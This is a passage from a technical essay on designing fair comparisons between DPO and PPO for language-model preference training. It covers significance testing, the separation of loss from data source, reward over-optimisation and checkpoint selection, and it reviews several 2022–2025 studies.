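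The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each must be significant at 0.25%, and detecting a true 60% win rate with a perfect judge takes about 370 prompts instead of 195. Holm's version is at least as powerful. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by 20, the next with 5% divided by 19, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Both are stricter than necessary for neighbouring temperatures or checkpoints, whose results tend to rise and fall together.

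It is usually better to design a study that needs fewer significance tests. Researchers can name one main comparison, such as DPO against PPO at each method's chosen temperature and checkpoint, and plot the other comparisons without claiming significance for any of them.

### What to fix before looking at the results

Besides the rules for the judge, a DPO–PPO study should write down:

- The main comparison and the smallest difference that would matter in practice. A team that would switch methods only for a 60% win rate needs far fewer prompts than one that cares about 54%.
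- The number of prompts, raters and training runs, based on a small pilot. A standard deviation from three runs can be several times too low, so the plan should allow for a larger one.
- When to stop. Checking for significance after every 100 prompts and stopping at the first success raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 19% over ten checks.
- What the interval covers. Fiedler asks for this explicitly, since an interval may reflect the test prompts, the human labels, repeated judging or some combination. For a claim about methods it must also cover training runs, for example by redrawing both runs and prompts in the bootstrap.
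- What happens to failed runs. Dropping PPO runs that collapse, after seeing their win rates, answers how good PPO is when it works. Keeping them answers what a team should expect from one attempt. For Huang and colleagues' 1B models the two answers would be very different, so a study should report both and say in advance which is the main result.

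## Separating the algorithm from the data it learns from

The usual comparison of offline DPO with PPO changes both the loss and the source of the training responses. If PPO performs better, its fresh samples may be the reason, and DPO might have done just as well with them.

### Crossing the loss with the data source

A two-by-two design varies the loss and the data source separately:

| | Fixed responses | Fresh responses from the current policy |
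|---|---|---|
| Direct loss (DPO, IPO) | Offline DPO | Online DPO |
| Policy-gradient loss (PPO) | Offline PPO, rarely run | PPO |

Suppose offline DPO beats a reference on 55% of prompts, online DPO on 62% and PPO on 64%. A study without online DPO would report a 9-point lead for PPO. Including online DPO would show that 7 of those points come from the change of data and 2 from the change of loss.

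Offline PPO is hard to run because, with fixed responses, the probability ratio that PPO clips drifts further from 1 as training goes on, and clipping blocks more and more of the update. But without an offline PPO run, researchers can't tell whether fresh data improves results as much with PPO's loss as with DPO's.

The design also does not control for a third difference, the source of the labels. Online DPO must label its new pairs, usually with a reward model fitted to the original ones, so going online changes the labels as well as the responses. An extra run of offline DPO on a fixed set of samples from the SFT model, labelled by the same reward model, can separate the two effects.

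### Over-optimisation and KL as a budget

Past some point, raising a reward model's score makes the responses worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO and best-of-n to optimise responses against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

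The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the curves well:

$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a' - b'd)$$

The constants depend on factors such as the size of the proxy and its training data. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, for example, PPO's gold score reaches 1.52 at a KL divergence of 5 nats, which is already most of the improvement. It peaks at 1.79 at 20 nats and falls to 1.11 at 80 nats.

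However, different methods use this KL budget differently. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n both to improve and to over-optimise, but it reached a higher peak. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how much optimisation two algorithms have done. Policy changes unrelated to the reward also add to KL. Plotting quality against KL is still useful for finding the best result at each distance from the SFT model, but a PPO peak at 30 nats and a DPO peak at 10 would not show that PPO had over-optimised more.

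Their experiments also cast some doubt on the usefulness of the KL penalty. At a given divergence, the penalty raised PPO's proxy score but left its gold score unchanged, so it worked much like stopping early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the hyperparameters.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, a direct method with a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each. Win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as divergence increased for all three losses, and the formula for PPO fitted these curves too. The 1B models began to decline almost immediately. IPO declined least, with little or no decline at 6.9B.

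### Final checkpoints and best checkpoints

In the same experiments, most 6.9B runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate in the first quarter of a single pass over the data, then got worse. A study that tests only the final model would miss this peak. Here is an invented example:

| Share of training completed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO win rate | 60% | 58% | 55% | 51% |
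| PPO win rate | 49% | 54% | 57% | 56% |

PPO leads by 5 points at the end of training, but DPO leads by 3 if each method uses its best checkpoint. Both figures are correct, but the first reflects the training schedules, and DPO's was too long. The best checkpoints are a better measure of what each method can do, provided that the researcher chooses them on validation prompts and saves the same number of checkpoints for each method.

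Selecting checkpoints for only one method is worse than selecting them for both or for neither. Xu, Fu and colleagues seem to have selected checkpoints only for PPO, which could have inflated PPO's lead if their DPO runs also peaked early.

### One loss with two sources of responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the top row of the two-by-two design, using the IPO loss throughout. The offline version drew its pairs from a fixed dataset, while the online version sampled them from the current policy. They left out PPO because it isn't clear how to run it offline, and because they wanted to avoid the complications of training a value model.

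The experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained a gold preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels, then used it to relabel the dataset.
2. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
3. For the online runs, they first trained a proxy preference model of the same size on those pairs. The proxy then labelled new responses from the policy as training went on.
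4. The gold model compared each checkpoint's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed benchmark policy. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model.

They repeated the comparison between online and offline training on four datasets: Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. With both methods, win rates rose and then fell as divergence grew. The online runs generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence, and their peak was higher on all four datasets. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two.

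The tuning makes this result more convincing. The online runs used one configuration, while the offline curves pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of β and two training lengths, so the offline arm did worse despite having many more chances to find a good setting. However, the online configuration came partly from earlier work and had been tuned extensively on the summaries, which gave the online arm a good starting point there.

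### Testing the obvious explanations

Online training may do better because it covers more responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair that the online run generated, in batches of 32 over 4,000 steps. Training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run almost exactly, since the policy starts from the same point and sees the same data. They then shuffled the pairs and trained offline on them. Coverage was identical to the online run's, but the win rates were hardly better than with the ordinary offline data, except on Chatbot Arena, where they came much closer to the online results.

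So the timing of the data matters as well as its content. The policy seems to learn more from a step-3,500 pair at step 3,500 than at step 10, when it would rarely generate either response. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the samples can be slightly out of date.

Another explanation is that the offline responses were too poor to learn from. Tang and colleagues had the gold model label pairs of responses from the final online policy, which generally had a very high win rate. Offline training on these better responses improved the SFT model only slightly. Pairing a response from step 800 with one from step 4,000 also worked badly. Training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the SFT model, because the policy then started with responses it was likely to give.

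This helps explain DPO's strong result on film reviews, where the SFT model wrote all the completions in the preference pairs. It also means that a researcher who tries to improve DPO's dataset by adding responses from a much stronger model could make DPO look worse.

Classification accuracy, the remaining explanation, doesn't account for the online policies' better responses. DPO and IPO train a policy to tell the better response from the worse one, but the online policies ranked no more than about half of the dataset's pairs correctly, while the offline policies ranked 60% to 70% correctly. Among the offline runs alone, accuracy and win rate had little correlation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found the same for DPO and SLiC, and for IPO within each model size. Accuracy on preference pairs is therefore a poor way to choose a DPO checkpoint.

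When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with plain fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the online version still did better on most of the datasets. But offline training on the shuffled data now matched it, so coverage could account for the gap with this simpler loss. The benefit of fresh samples therefore depends partly on the loss, and researchers can only detect this by testing all four cells. Tang and colleagues also tried policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, and found that the gap narrowed slowly with size.

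### How far the result carries over to PPO

The experiment shows that fresh data can produce a gap without any change to the loss function. Because no run used PPO, it doesn't show how much of a particular gap between PPO and DPO came from fresh data. The models were also small, even for 2024.

The evaluation also has weaknesses. The 2,048 prompts came from the training set, so the win rates don't measure how well either version performs on new prompts. The benchmark policy was trained with online IPO against the gold model, which made it a strong opponent but may have favoured the online arm. If two policies write similar responses, the judge's choice between them is closer to random, which would raise a weaker policy's win rate towards 50%. Comparing the best online and offline checkpoints directly would have avoided this problem.

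The preferences may also have been unusually easy for the proxy to learn, because they came from a larger model of the same family and were probably simpler and more consistent than those of a group of people. A proxy fitted to human labels might make more mistakes on fresh responses, and online training would then gain less. The main result is still plausible, since it held on four datasets, but the size of the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

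### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, did test PPO, and measured its effect alongside three other choices. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and averaged results over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The SFT model scored 56.8. DPO and PPO used the same labelled pairs, which PPO's reward model learned from:

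| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO was ahead on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. A paired t-test on these five differences gives a p-value of about 0.04, so the lead is probably real but small. It was also uneven, with PPO gaining 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, but losing 2.5 on truthfulness.

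The choice of dataset mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's average score varied by 6.3 points across the five datasets, about nine times PPO's average lead over DPO. DPO trained on UltraFeedback beat PPO trained on any of the other four. Differences between published DPO and PPO models trained on different data therefore mostly reflect the datasets.

A reward model that does much better in best-of-n sampling may improve PPO only slightly. Increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 sampling on the benchmarks with long answers, from 5.8 points to 10.3. With PPO, the same change raised the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that came from grade-school maths, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%.

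PPO did better when its prompts matched the test. With the 70B reward model and prompts from the maths benchmark's training set, it reached 62% accuracy, compared with 46% for the SFT model. Adding maths and coding prompts to a general mixture didn't help overall, and with a Llama 3 8B model it lowered the average score from 65.8 to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

Ivison and colleagues changed both factors in the two-by-two design at once, so PPO's 0.7-point lead combines the effects of its loss and its fresh samples, and one of these effects could be negative. The lead is much smaller than the gaps other studies attribute to online training, perhaps because many of the 11 benchmarks measure knowledge and skills that preference training hardly changes. PPO's average lead on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was larger, at 3.4 points.

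### Why fresh samples help

It is odd that online training helps, because the reward model learns from the same pairs as offline DPO. Its labels for new responses therefore can't contain any human judgements that weren't already in those pairs. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) try to explain this in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

Both arms of the experiment used the DPO loss and the same hyperparameters, with Pythia models and Reddit summaries. The offline arm trained on the human-labelled pairs. For the online arm, the starting policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same human-labelled pairs ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO led by 10 to 12 points, and the gap stayed roughly constant as the amount of preference data varied. A second pass of offline training did not close the gap, and the online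 arm gained little from nearly three times as many prompts.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only among policies that do well by that rule. Offline DPO has to search among all policies, including many that fit the labelled pairs but correspond to no simple rule. Their evidence that the rule is simple is that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of n summaries as reward models as large as the policy.

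If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and two experiments supported this. A round of online training added at most about 1 point to offline DPO when the summaries were two words long, and nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L.

Both experiments' results can be explained in other ways. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and better coverage alone should narrow the gap. In the ROUGE-L experiment, a reward model can't predict a summary's overlap with a reference it has never seen, so its labels for new summaries would be poor. Any theory of online training predicts little benefit from poor labels.

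Another of their experiments supports a simpler explanation for part of the gap. They replaced the human-labelled pairs, which came from a variety of models, with pairs written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then did about as well as online DPO starting from the SFT model. The 10 to 12 points may therefore have come largely from training on the policy's own responses. A further round of online training still improved the offline DPO model. By then the policy had changed, and the new pairs matched its current responses. This fits the shuffling experiment by Tang and colleagues. Swamy and colleagues' account is still needed to explain why the reward model can label those new responses accurately enough to be useful.

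Fresh samples also make the KL penalty work properly. Write $\rho$ for the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. Near the start of training, when ρ is small, the loss on a pair is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \;\approx\; \log 2 \;-\; \frac{\beta\rho}{2} \;+\; \frac{\beta^2\rho^2}{8}$$

The middle term raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, and the squared term restrains the policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier result that, for pairs sampled from the current policy, the squared term pulls in the same direction as a KL penalty. With fixed pairs, the squared term restrains the policy only on the old responses. The further the policy moves from those responses, the less the term controls what it writes.

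### Reweighting the fixed pairs

Nguyen and colleagues tried to get the benefit of fresh samples without generating any. They multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

so that pairs the current policy would be likely to write count for more. This is importance sampling, a standard way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. They cap the weight to stop a few pairs from dominating.

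For the earlier example pair, with log-ratios of +2 and −3 after training, the weight is $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If both responses had become less likely, with log-ratios of −3 and −8, ordinary DPO would have the same loss, but the weight would be $e^{-11}$, about 0.00002. The policy almost stops learning from pairs whose responses have become much less likely, which works like automatic early stopping.

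With Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries and a weak KL penalty, most of the other offline methods tested peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The reweighted version levelled off at roughly 30 nats without declining. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 chose the reweighted version's responses over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's, averaged over three seeds.

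Reweighting can't add responses that are missing from the dataset, so it can't fully replace sampling. The theory assumes that the reference policy generated the response pairs, which isn't true of the original Reddit and Anthropic data. The main experiments had no online or PPO runs, so they don't show how much of the online advantage reweighting recovers. In a comparison with PPO, reweighted DPO would be a useful additional arm, because it should reduce over-optimisation with almost no extra compute.

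### Online DPO against reinforcement learning

To find out what the loss contributes, one has to compare online DPO with a reinforcement learning method on equally fresh data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with GRPO instead of PPO, starting every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its offline DPO is a better control than most because the starting model generated its training responses and the rewards came from the same sources as in the other runs: an answer checker for maths and an open reward model for general instructions.

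They also tested semi-online DPO, in which responses come from a copy of the model that is several training steps out of date. The table shows accuracy on the Math500 maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge.

| | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
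| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Going from offline to online DPO added 5 points on maths, 22 on AlpacaEval and 12 on Arena-Hard. The policy therefore needed new pairs as it changed, not just pairs from the starting model. Switching from online DPO to GRPO made much less difference, lowering scores by 0.6 points on maths and 5.1 on AlpacaEval and raising them by 3.9 on Arena-Hard. The Arena-Hard gain depends on the judge. With an older version of GPT-4 as judge, online DPO led by 62.8 to 59.1.

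The maths difference is well within the error, since each score has a standard error of more than 1 point. Those standard errors come from sampling 50 answers per problem, so they leave out variation between training runs. The chat differences are larger, but without repeated runs it is hard to say whether they come from the loss function or the random seed.

Semi-online DPO nearly matched online DPO on most of the tests. On maths, updating the generating model only every 100 steps gave the highest score, 58.9%, but on chat the same interval made training too unstable with the settings used. Slightly old samples are convenient because many machines can generate them in parallel while training continues.

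Some online DPO runs diverged suddenly, and on maths the responses could collapse to very short ones if the reference policy stayed fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced the risk by updating the reference policy along with the generating model. This update is reasonable when comparing whole recipes, but it changes the objective, so a study of the loss alone would need the same moving reference in both arms.

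The evidence on PPO itself is thinner and mixed. In Xu, Fu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, iterative DPO closed well over half of the reward gap but stayed behind PPO, while in Spangher's benchmark online DPO beat PPO by about 10 points. PPO had the more careful tuning in the first study and a narrow hyperparameter search in the second, which could account for the disagreement. Settling it would require running online DPO and PPO with several seeds each and the same reward model, prompts, number of samples per prompt and reference policy.
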